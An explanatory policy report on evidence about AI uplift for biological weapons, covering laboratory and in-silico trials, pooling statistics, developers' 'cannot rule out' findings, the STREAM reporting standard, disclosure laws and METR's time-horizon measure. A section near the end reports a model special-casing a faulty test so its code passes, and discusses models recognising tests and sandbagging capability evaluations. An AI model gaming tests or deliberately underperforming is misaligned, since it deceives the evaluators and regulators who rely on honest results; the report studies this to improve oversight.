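*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks and received no training in how to do them. Together, the tasks stood in for making a virus, using non-dangerous substitutes. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers.

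The best earlier evidence of this kind came from pilots with ten people or fewer. One of them, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025), tested Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had never done laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues preregistered completion of the three core tasks as their main outcome. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of the 76 people without (6.6%). If two more people with models had finished, the model group would have had the higher completion rate.

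The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Reporting "no significant difference" as "no effect" treats the ratio as exactly 1.0, when the data are compatible with any value in this range.

The trial was too small because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, or about 14 people against 31. Forecasters in a companion survey expected 12% and 27%, or about 9 against 21. Only 5 people in the internet group finished, so the model group would have needed 13 completions for the difference to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues calculated that if models doubled the odds of success, which would mean 9 or 10 completions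 instead of 5, a trial of this size would detect the effect only 36% of the time.

They therefore ran a further analysis after seeing the data, using a Bayesian model that combines all five tasks. It estimates that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Its upper limit matches that of the main result only by coincidence. The model puts the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. This analysis pools tasks within one trial with the same participants, so it isn't a meta-analysis, and it should carry less weight than an analysis planned beforehand.

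Other results also suggest a small benefit. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps, but these comparisons are not independent because the same people produced all of them. On the cell-culture task, 53 people succeeded with models and 42 without, a difference that just misses statistical significance (p = 0.059). It becomes significant (p = 0.025) if the analysis excludes the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that AI "did improve" performance on this task, which is a stronger claim than the comparison of everyone they randomised supports.

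Participants with models became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Heavier users of AI did no better at cell culture than lighter users. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for some tasks but often made errors on others, and a novice would find those errors hard to spot.

In their abstract, Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit. A sentence with the numbers would serve an official better: "Of 77 novices with AI, 4 finished the work, compared with 5 of 76 without AI, and the trial was too small to rule out AI either halving or doubling the chance of success." The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and the researchers caution against reading it as a worst-case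 estimate.

### A fourfold gain in the same month

Also in February 2026, a team from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio reported a very different number in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). They tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, from multiple-choice questions to programming. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

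The overall figure of 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) rather than the share of right answers. Zhang and colleagues describe a roughly fourfold gain on one benchmark as the most extreme case, and an average can't exceed the most extreme case. If novices without AI get 20% right, an odds ratio of 4.16 means that novices with AI get 51% right, which is a large improvement of about two and a half times.

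The design was looser than the laboratory trial's. Ten people did all the work on six of the eight benchmarks, alternating between working with and without AI, and a few participants found some of the questions online. But these faults can't easily explain such a large effect. Models working alone often outscored novices working with models, so participants sometimes made the answers worse.

Both trials used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Their results most likely differ because the tasks were different. The models were very good at answering questions about biology but much less able to get a beginner through weeks of manual work. An official who received only one of the two papers would probably draw the wrong conclusion about the other kind of task.

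### What pooling would do

An obvious remedy is to combine the trials. The common-effect method described earlier, in which each trial counts in proportion to its precision, assumes that every trial estimates one true uplift and that only chance separates their results. A random-effects meta-analysis drops this assumption. It supposes that each trial has its own true uplift, scattered around an overall average, and estimates both the average and the scatter. Trial $i$ then gets the weight

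$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

where $s_i$ is the trial's standard error and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true uplifts. When $\tau$ is large, precise trials lose much of their advantage, because even a perfect measurement of one task reveals little about the others.

Here are three invented trials of a single model:

| Task | Uplift (points) | Standard error | Weight, common effect | Weight, random effects |
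|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | 0 | 4 | 44% | 36% |
| Written plan | 12 | 8 | 11% | 29% |
| Quiz | 24 | 4 | 44% | 36% |

Both methods give an average uplift of 12 points. To estimate the scatter, the analyst squares each trial's distance from 12, divides by the square of its standard error and adds the results to get 144/16 + 0 + 144/16 = 18. Chance alone would give about 2, one less than the number of trials. A standard formula converts the excess of 16 into a variance of 192, so $\tau$ is about 14 points.

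The 95% interval for the average is 7 to 17 points under the common-effect method, which looks like solid evidence of a moderate uplift, but −5 to +29 under the random-effects method. The true uplift in a new trial on another task could plausibly lie anywhere from −20 to +44, even if the analyst knew the scatter exactly. A minister who heard "12 points on average" would not learn that the model helped a great deal with quizzes but didn't help with laboratory work.

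The real trials are harder still to combine:

| Study | Participants | Task | AI models | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 36, in teams | Attack plan on paper | Two models | Viability, nine-point scale |
| OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | Five written tasks | GPT-4, without refusals for experts | Accuracy, ten-point scale |
| Anthropic | Groups of 8 to 10 | Acquisition plan on paper | Claude, safeguards removed | Rubric score |
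| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks in a laboratory | Several, classifiers off | Completion of tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Questions and programming | Several, safeguards on | Accuracy |

Dividing each difference by the spread of scores in its trial would put the results on one scale, but a one-unit gain on a written plan would still mean something different for an attack than one in a laboratory. Five trials are also too few to estimate well how much results vary between trials, or to work out which design feature caused the variation.

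The baseline is also changing, because all five studies compare AI with the internet and ordinary searches now include AI answers. Hong and colleagues had to block these answers, and Zhang and colleagues told their control group to avoid them. The "internet only" group therefore has less help than most people now have at home. A government deciding about a new model may find a comparison with last year's models more useful, but none of these trials was designed to make that comparison.

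The studies are also less independent than a meta-analysis would assume. Jasper Götting is the lead author of the Virology Capabilities Test, co-wrote the paper by Zhang and colleagues, and sat on the committee that adjudicated outcomes for Hong and colleagues. The same ideas about what to measure recur from study to study, although this overlap in personnel is not a sign of bias in such a small field.

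Results also go out of date within months. Two new models came out during the laboratory trial, one of them in its last week. The trial ended in August 2025, and its paper, dated 18 February 2026, cites OpenAI and Anthropic system cards for newer models. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that most public multiple-choice benchmarks on biological risk have also saturated quickly. Models now score near the maximum, so the tests no longer distinguish between them.

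Negative results become outdated faster than positive ones. If a 2025 model helped novices, its successors probably can too, unless their safeguards stop them, but a failure to help is little evidence about better models. A pooled average that includes GPT-4 from 2024 would therefore tend to understate what current models can do. As of October 2026, no laboratory trial with models released that year seems to have been published.

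### What the International AI Safety Report told governments

The second edition of the report came out fifteen days before the date on the laboratory trial. In it, Bengio and colleagues described the evidence of real-world uplift as "mixed", which was fair. They contrasted Anthropic's recent acquisition trial, which found "substantial assistance", with earlier studies, apparently those of RAND and OpenAI, which found no effect or small, mostly insignificant effects.

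The passage is less fair in its details. Bengio and colleagues call Anthropic's trial a "real-world uplift study", although its participants only wrote plans. They give neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect, and only the asterisk on the reference shows that the result came from a company. They criticise the earlier studies for small samples, but OpenAI's earlier study had about 25 people in each arm, more than the 8 to 10 in each of Anthropic's groups. They also point out that the older studies used weaker models, which is a better reason to prefer the newer one.

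The key information box at the top of the section includes no uplift trial. Its only specific result is that a recent model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. The box also includes a caution that the effect on actual risk is very uncertain, partly because uplift studies are so hard to run. But a striking percentage is easier to remember than a general caution, and for an official who reads only the box, the main evidence on what people can do with a model is a test of the model's own knowledge.

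Bengio and colleagues also write that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI can provide "substantially more" help with weapons development than the internet alone, and that larger studies are needed to confirm this. They mention that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, had helped fund an uplift study whose results were not yet out. This was almost certainly the laboratory trial, which lists the Forum among its funders. This larger study came out two weeks later and neither confirmed nor refuted the claim for laboratory work.

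As of October 2026, the series did not seem to have published another update, so its advice to governments did not yet reflect the trial. An official relying on the series would still have the February summary, which leads with the virology score and omits the laboratory result. A revised summary would need to separate answering questions from laboratory work, for example: "AI models greatly improve novices' answers to biology questions. In the one large laboratory trial, few novices finished, with or without AI, and any benefit from AI was probably modest."

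### What stays unpublished

Governments and the public also see only part of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who test AI on real weapons tasks, or publish what they find, may violate national security laws, the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some findings are information hazards, meaning they could help an attacker. Work on how states might use AI is often classified. Researchers therefore tend to study harmless substitute tasks, and some evaluators withhold their results entirely.

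Even published trials can leave out important information. OpenAI withheld its list of tasks and its scoring rubric, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous an answer scoring 8 out of 10 would be. Hong and colleagues published their statistical code and plan, but only after an advisory board had considered the risks and authorised publication. Two of their funders, the Frontier Model Forum and the charity Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on that board. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

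According to the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic agreed to give the British and American testing institutes a "minimally redacted" copy of its capabilities report. Officials at those institutes may therefore know details that a legislator reading their advice can't check.

This secrecy could make the public record understate the danger, because the most alarming results are the most likely to be too dangerous to publish. In medicine, by contrast, publication bias mostly hides disappointing trials, so treatments look better than they are. Suppose five biosecurity trials find uplifts of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 30 points, an average of 12. If the researchers withhold the last one as hazardous, a reviewer who includes every published study will find an average of only 7.5. Commercial motives could bias the record either way, since a developer may want to reassure its customers or to justify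 its safeguards. Outsiders can't estimate the overall bias without knowing how many trials are missing.

A public register would help with that count. Developers and institutes could record each trial before it starts, with its date, the number of participants and the size of effect that would concern them. Afterwards they could state whether the result exceeded that size, without describing the tasks. Hong and colleagues registered their trial this way, which is partly why readers can tell which of its results were planned and which came later. If nobody can safely publish a trial, a minister could at least learn from the register that it exists.

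## Developers' system cards and the phrase "cannot rule out"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025, partly because of its acquisition trial. It said it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI has since used the same phrase about one of its own models. A minister who reads "cannot rule out" in a briefing could easily mistake it for an admission that the model is dangerous, or for a legal disclaimer.

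### Below, above or undecided

A developer that has set a capability threshold may find that a new model is below it or above it, or that the evidence doesn't settle the question. In the last case, developers usually say publicly that they "cannot rule out" that the model is above the threshold.

Suppose the developer of Model K, the invented model from the opening section, has promised stronger safeguards for any model that raises novices' success rate by 20 percentage points or more. The trial with 40 novices gave an uplift of 15 points, with an interval from −15 to +45. That range includes 20, so the developer cannot rule out that Model K is over the threshold. Adding the second trial narrows the interval to between −6 and +18, so the developer can now place the same model below the threshold with reasonable confidence. An interval from 25 to 45 would have put it above.

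A cautious developer adds the safeguards both when its model is above the threshold and when it can't tell, because leaving out needed safeguards could lead to deaths, while adding needless ones costs money and annoys legitimate users. A government has more reason to treat the two findings differently. If a model is above the threshold, AI can now give that kind of help, and rival models of similar ability probably can too, including any released without safeguards. If the developer can't tell, the government has learned that nobody can rule out the danger any longer, and paying for better tests may be more useful than writing a new rule.

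Undecided findings are common because of the way developers test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A model that does badly on a rule-out test is safely below the threshold. A rule-in test has to show that the model is above it, which is harder and usually takes an uplift trial with people. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests.

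A high score on a rule-out test proves little. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for system cards, includes an invented example in which science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks an expert's skill, but a score above 60% is only minor evidence of that skill, because choosing from a list is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. As models improve, they score too high on the easy tests before anyone has finished the hard ones, and in the meantime developers can't rule out the capabilities being tested.

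### Claude Opus 4

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use such a weapon. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, then requires a set of protections called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard.

Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4 from different stages of training, including some without safety training, and reported all their scores to the decision-makers. One internal team wrote up the results and another criticised the write-up before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. They knew that Opus 4 was better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, at tasks related to acquiring viruses, and that it had behaved more worryingly in sessions with outside experts.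 Several of those experts reported that it performed "qualitatively differently from any model they had previously tested". Most of this evidence compares Opus 4 with older models, so it shows that the model had moved closer to the threshold but not whether it had reached it.

The safeguards did not depend on that evidence alone. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that, after launching Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections, whether or not it had found them necessary by then. It wanted to be ready before the protections became compulsory and to start learning from their faults. A reader who judges the test results by the safeguards will therefore think the results more alarming than they were.

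Anthropic stated its uncertainty plainly in the body of the system card, calling the decision to release Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard "precautionary" and "provisional". The card's shorter passages are less careful. Its abstract gives only the decision, and a box at the head of the chapter on dangerous capabilities lists ASL-3 among the "safeguards required", although Anthropic had not determined that its policy required it. The abstract of the activation report, published the same month, does explain this uncertainty. The two documents also differ on Sonnet 4, which kept the ordinary protections. In the system card its improvements "remained below" the level of concern, while in the activation report they "did not approach" it.

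One sentence would have been useful to an official: "Anthropic does not know whether Claude Opus 4 can significantly help a novice to make a weapon, and is adding safeguards while it finds out." The company also reserved the right to switch the safeguards off if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Its new filters, which block dangerous questions and answers as they occur, at first covered only biological weapons, although the threshold was broader.

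Anthropic was more definite about the next level up, stating that it had ruled out the need for the ASL-4 Standard. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the company promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3, and that its May 2025 policy contained no public definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. The system card describes the threat in general terms, as help for state-level attackers or teams with similar resources. This shows what Anthropic was worried about, but it does not let an outsider check the claim, because ruling out the need for ASL-4 requires a defined threshold that the model can be shown not to have reached.

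### OpenAI's two ratings

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it rated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as "High" for biological and chemical capability. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system had crossed the threshold. A hurried reader can misread "High" more easily than Anthropic's "cannot rule out", which makes the uncertainty explicit. The rating looks the same whether a developer reached it by measurement or by caution, so it has to be reported with an explanation.

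OpenAI's finding on GPT-6 Astra went from undecided to definite in 25 days. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level for cyber capability on its scale. On 1 September, it declared that Astra had reached that level. The August statement described a gap in OpenAI's evidence, so a briefing that summarised both statements as "OpenAI warns of critical cyber risk" would have hidden the more important news that OpenAI had since reached a definite finding.

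A precautionary rating may persist because, once the safeguards are in place, a developer has little commercial reason to pay for the expensive trial that would show whether the rating is warranted, particularly if the result might be unwelcome. Regulators could ask the developer when it expects to know and which test it plans to use.

### "Very low" and "low"

Developers also rate risk directly in words. Anthropic used "very low" in its card for Claude Opus 5 and "low" in its card for Claude Opus 5.5. The change suggests that the newer model carries more risk, but the words don't show how much more. If "very low" means a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster and "low" means 1 in 1,000, the risk has risen tenfold. The estimate might also have stayed the same while Anthropic became less sure of it. A regulator would want to respond differently to a more dangerous model than to a less certain developer.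 The climate panel's scale, described earlier, separates probability from confidence for this reason.

Vague wording is normal in the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The frameworks often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Without a fixed definition of "low" risk, outsiders cannot show that a developer was wrong to change a model's risk rating or leave it unchanged.

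### What a card should contain

STREAM is an attempt to make the evidence behind such words visible. Its authors consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version, from August 2025, covers benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons and has 28 criteria:

| Category | What the developer should report | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The capability and the threat it relates to; which scores would rule the capability in or out; a sample question with an answer | 3 |
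| Construction and grading | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; how experts wrote and checked the answer key. For human graders: who they were, how they graded and how far they agreed. For automated graders: which model, how it graded and whether anyone checked it | 9 |
| Elicitation (drawing out the model's ability) | The exact version tested; the safeguards switched on and any attempts to get round them; the prompts, tools and computing limits | 3 |
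| Performance | Average, maximum or other summary scores; the uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions | 3 |
| Baseline | For a human comparison: who took part, how they scored and under what conditions. Otherwise: why there was none, and what to compare the score with instead | 5 |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have changed it; a forecast for the coming months; the time staff had to consider the results before release; any notable disagreements | 5 |

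Each STREAM criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth one point. A developer may leave out dangerous details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in the card. Information that appears only in another document does not count. STREAM measures only reporting, so a card that honestly describes a poor test can get full marks.

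Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three cards from the spring of 2025, before it existed. They had helped to write STREAM, and they chose cards that were among the most detailed of the time. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment. Some criteria are alternatives, so no more than 23 applied to any one test:

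| Card | Criteria met at least in part |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test |

Between them, the three cards at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so each developer could improve considerably by copying the others. Three missing details show how an omission can change the message.

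Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, and the new model did somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the comparison. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test. It used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which helped develop the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI named the format in its system card but did not explain how it affected the scores, so an official would have concluded that o3 knew no more about virology than o1.

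Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons without printing a sample. Readers therefore can't tell whether the questions tested textbook knowledge or the planning an attacker would need. A sample with the dangerous words blacked out would have helped them judge this.

None of the three cards met the criterion on what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. This is the most damaging gap for a claim like "cannot rule out". Anthropic publishes a threshold for each test, but Reed and colleagues point out that readers also need to know how the developer combines the results. STREAM gives a sample answer in which a developer tells two government institutes beforehand that it will raise a model's rating if at least three of five listed results occur. Such a rule would let outsiders check whether "cannot rule out" followed from the tests.

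Refusals are another source of false reassurance. In pre-release tests of an unnamed model, SecureBio compared it with others, including Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, which refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its datasets. Suppose a model refuses 60 questions out of 100 and answers 36 of the other 40 correctly. Its raw score is 36%, which looks harmless, but it was right on 90% of the questions it attempted. An attacker who gets around the refusals has a model whose accuracy is closer to 90%. SecureBio corrects for refusals, and after the correction Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 scored higher than the unnamed model on two tests.

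### How much documentation there is overall

STREAM covers a small and relatively well-documented part of AI testing. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) examines the rest. It describes a public database that gathers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and notes what is missing from each result.

At least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the test was missing from 96.5% of the results. The two settings most often missing were the limit on the length of the model's answers and the "temperature", which controls how random those answers are. None of the results from tests of AI agents included the agent's plan or its limits. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the wider information that the project looks for, such as what the test measures and its known weaknesses.

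Developers reported fewer of the basic evaluation settings than outsiders did. Across 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which both had published a score, outsiders reported 16.6% of these settings on average, and developers reported 0.0%.

Reuel and colleagues also found that in 98.2% of cases only one party had reported a score, so readers usually had nothing to check it against. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% limit in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences probably come from legitimate choices about how to run a test. But because about half of the results that can be cross-checked disagree, a single developer's score warrants more doubt than its confidence interval suggests.

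The 96.5% figure is about whether outsiders can check AI scores in general, so it would be wrong to tell a minister that 96.5% of safety tests are unreliable. A score with no recorded temperature may still be accurate. Much of the database comes from public leaderboards and automated imports, and it covers far more ordinary benchmarks than tests for weapons or hacking. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

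The project has a plain-language view for officials, in which a missing setting appears as a sentence saying that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model. In *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, the EvalEval Coalition, which runs the database, advises officials to treat a developer's score as "a claim, not an audited fact". It suggests quoting the share of a model's results that is fully documented and the share that comes from independent testers, and never using the database to call a model the safest. This is good advice, but the share of documented results can mislead. A model with fifty well-documented maths scores and no biology test would look better than one with ten incompletely documented scores that include the biology test an official needs.

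### What governments receive by law

Until recently developers decided for themselves what to publish. The European Union's AI Act now places legal duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can show it complies by signing the Act's code of practice, which obliges it to give its safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Signatories must also send the office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before they put the model on the market. They have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

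California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires more public disclosure. Large developers must publish their frameworks, which must also cover models used only inside the company. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. Other information, including regular summaries of the risks from internal use and reports of serious incidents, goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish a framework too, and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

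A legislator who has only the public card should at least ask whether the regulator has read the full report and agrees with the summary.

These laws also depend on what companies choose to promise. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. They gave the twelve frameworks a median score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Most of the companies avoided firm commitments to major steps, such as pausing development, by using phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". A regulator would struggle to prove that a company had violated such wording. A strict framework also exposes a developer to more fines than a vague one, so the law could encourage vagueness unless regulators set minimum standards.

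Stelling and colleagues think companies could improve on their low scores, since one that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would reach 54%. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification, which outsiders can detect only by comparing old and new versions.

### Trusting the developer's own tests

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. Anthropic could test versions of Opus 4 that had no safety training and track the model's abilities during training, which no outsider can do without the company's help. STREAM accepts that developers are often in the best position to interpret their own results.

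Developers also have a stake in those results, since a finding of "below the threshold" lets a company release its model sooner and with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's internal critics are a real check on the people who run the tests, but both teams report to the same chief executive. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks contained nothing on internal audit. In their assessment, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, while Anthropic scored 75%.

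Outside testing is often less thorough than the phrase "independently tested" suggests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. The EU code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. The paper proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers, with minimal background information. At the highest, they can examine its inner workings and have comprehensive information about it. If system cards stated the access level and how many days evaluators had, officials could tell a thorough outside test from a brief one.

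### When the model recognises the test

Even an honest developer with a good outside tester can be misled if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. The 2026 International AI Safety Report warned that models had become better at telling test settings from real use. A model that recognises a test might not change its behaviour, but it might behave unusually well in a test of its conduct, or deliberately do badly in a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

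Anthropic's card for Opus 4 describes a programming task in which the model had to write a function that checks version numbers, and one of the supplied tests was faulty. Opus 4 concluded that the test was probably wrong, then wrote code that looked up which test was running and returned the expected error only for that one. The episode shows that a model can use information about a test to produce the result that the test rewards. It isn't evidence of sandbagging on weapons questions, because the model could read the test and was trying to pass.

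Models' ability to recognise tests does the most harm to reassuring results. If 200 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability, and a test catches 90% of those 200 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 800, it clears 780 models, of which 20 (2.6%) are dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and deliberately hide the ability, the test clears 870 models, of which 110 (12.6%) are dangerous. A clean result is then almost five times as likely to be wrong. The share of flagged models that are harmless also rises, but by a smaller factor, from 18% to 31%, because the test flags fewer dangerous models.

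Developers who claim that a model is below a threshold therefore need evidence that it did not sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on the evaluations. They do not need this evidence to claim that a model is above the threshold, because a model cannot easily fake an ability it lacks. Possible sandbagging is one more reason for a developer to make the intermediate claim that it "cannot rule out" that the model has reached the threshold, even when the scores alone would put the model below it.

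None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers whether the model recognised the test, though Reuel and colleagues list awareness among the issues to address before a test begins. A developer could report this in two sentences of a system card, stating how often the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test and how its scores changed when the same questions looked like ordinary work.

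## METR's time horizon: one number for a complicated trend

A system card describes one model at one moment, but governments also want to know how fast AI is improving. The best-known answer is a chart by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. It plots each leading model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to the paper, AI could automate many month-long software tasks within five years if the trend continued and held for real software work.

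### How METR calculates it

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which range from finding a fact on the internet to training a small AI model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of latest results, explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

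AI agents then attempt each task, typically six to eight times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results, using the logarithm of task length. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) simplifies to

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate $p$:

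$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

### Five hours or half an hour

For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's original suite of 170 tasks gave a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Putting both into the formula, in minutes, gives the slope:

$$27 = 289\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)} \approx 0.58$$

With this slope, doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by only about a third. To get from even odds to four to one, the tasks have to be almost eleven times shorter. The same curve gives these lengths at other success rates:

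| Success rate | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 52 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

METR published only the 50% and 80% values, and the values at either end of the table are not credible. The suite has no task as long as 52 hours. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, estimates in a note for METR (2026) that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths.

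A press officer could therefore cite the same curve to say that AI can do five-hour tasks or half-hour tasks. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, those two claims are about two years of progress apart.

The choice of success rate can also change how fast AI seems to improve. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes. Opus 4.5, released a few months later, had double the 50% horizon but nearly the same 80% horizon. This is partly because the curve has only two parameters and has to fit short and long tasks together. Kwa acknowledges that a model that improves on the hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon as a result.

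A model's estimated time horizon depends on the curve fitted to its results. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed modelling METR's results with a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work in a task. A model with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would then have an 80% horizon of 93 minutes instead of 27. When METR tried other curves, the 80% horizons of recent models rose by up to 100% and their 50% horizons fell by up to 35%.

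On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate doesn't mean that a second attempt is likely to succeed where the first failed.

### How uncertain the values are

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, which moved the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes and narrowed the interval to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes.

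The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), an independent reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that 29% of all the tasks lack usable measured times. METR uses estimates for these tasks and thinks 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 12 hours could plausibly take a person anywhere from 3 to 48 hours.

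These errors do not fully cancel out, because the longest listed task times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates. This inflates the time horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction for this would cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, added in February 2026, by 25–40%.

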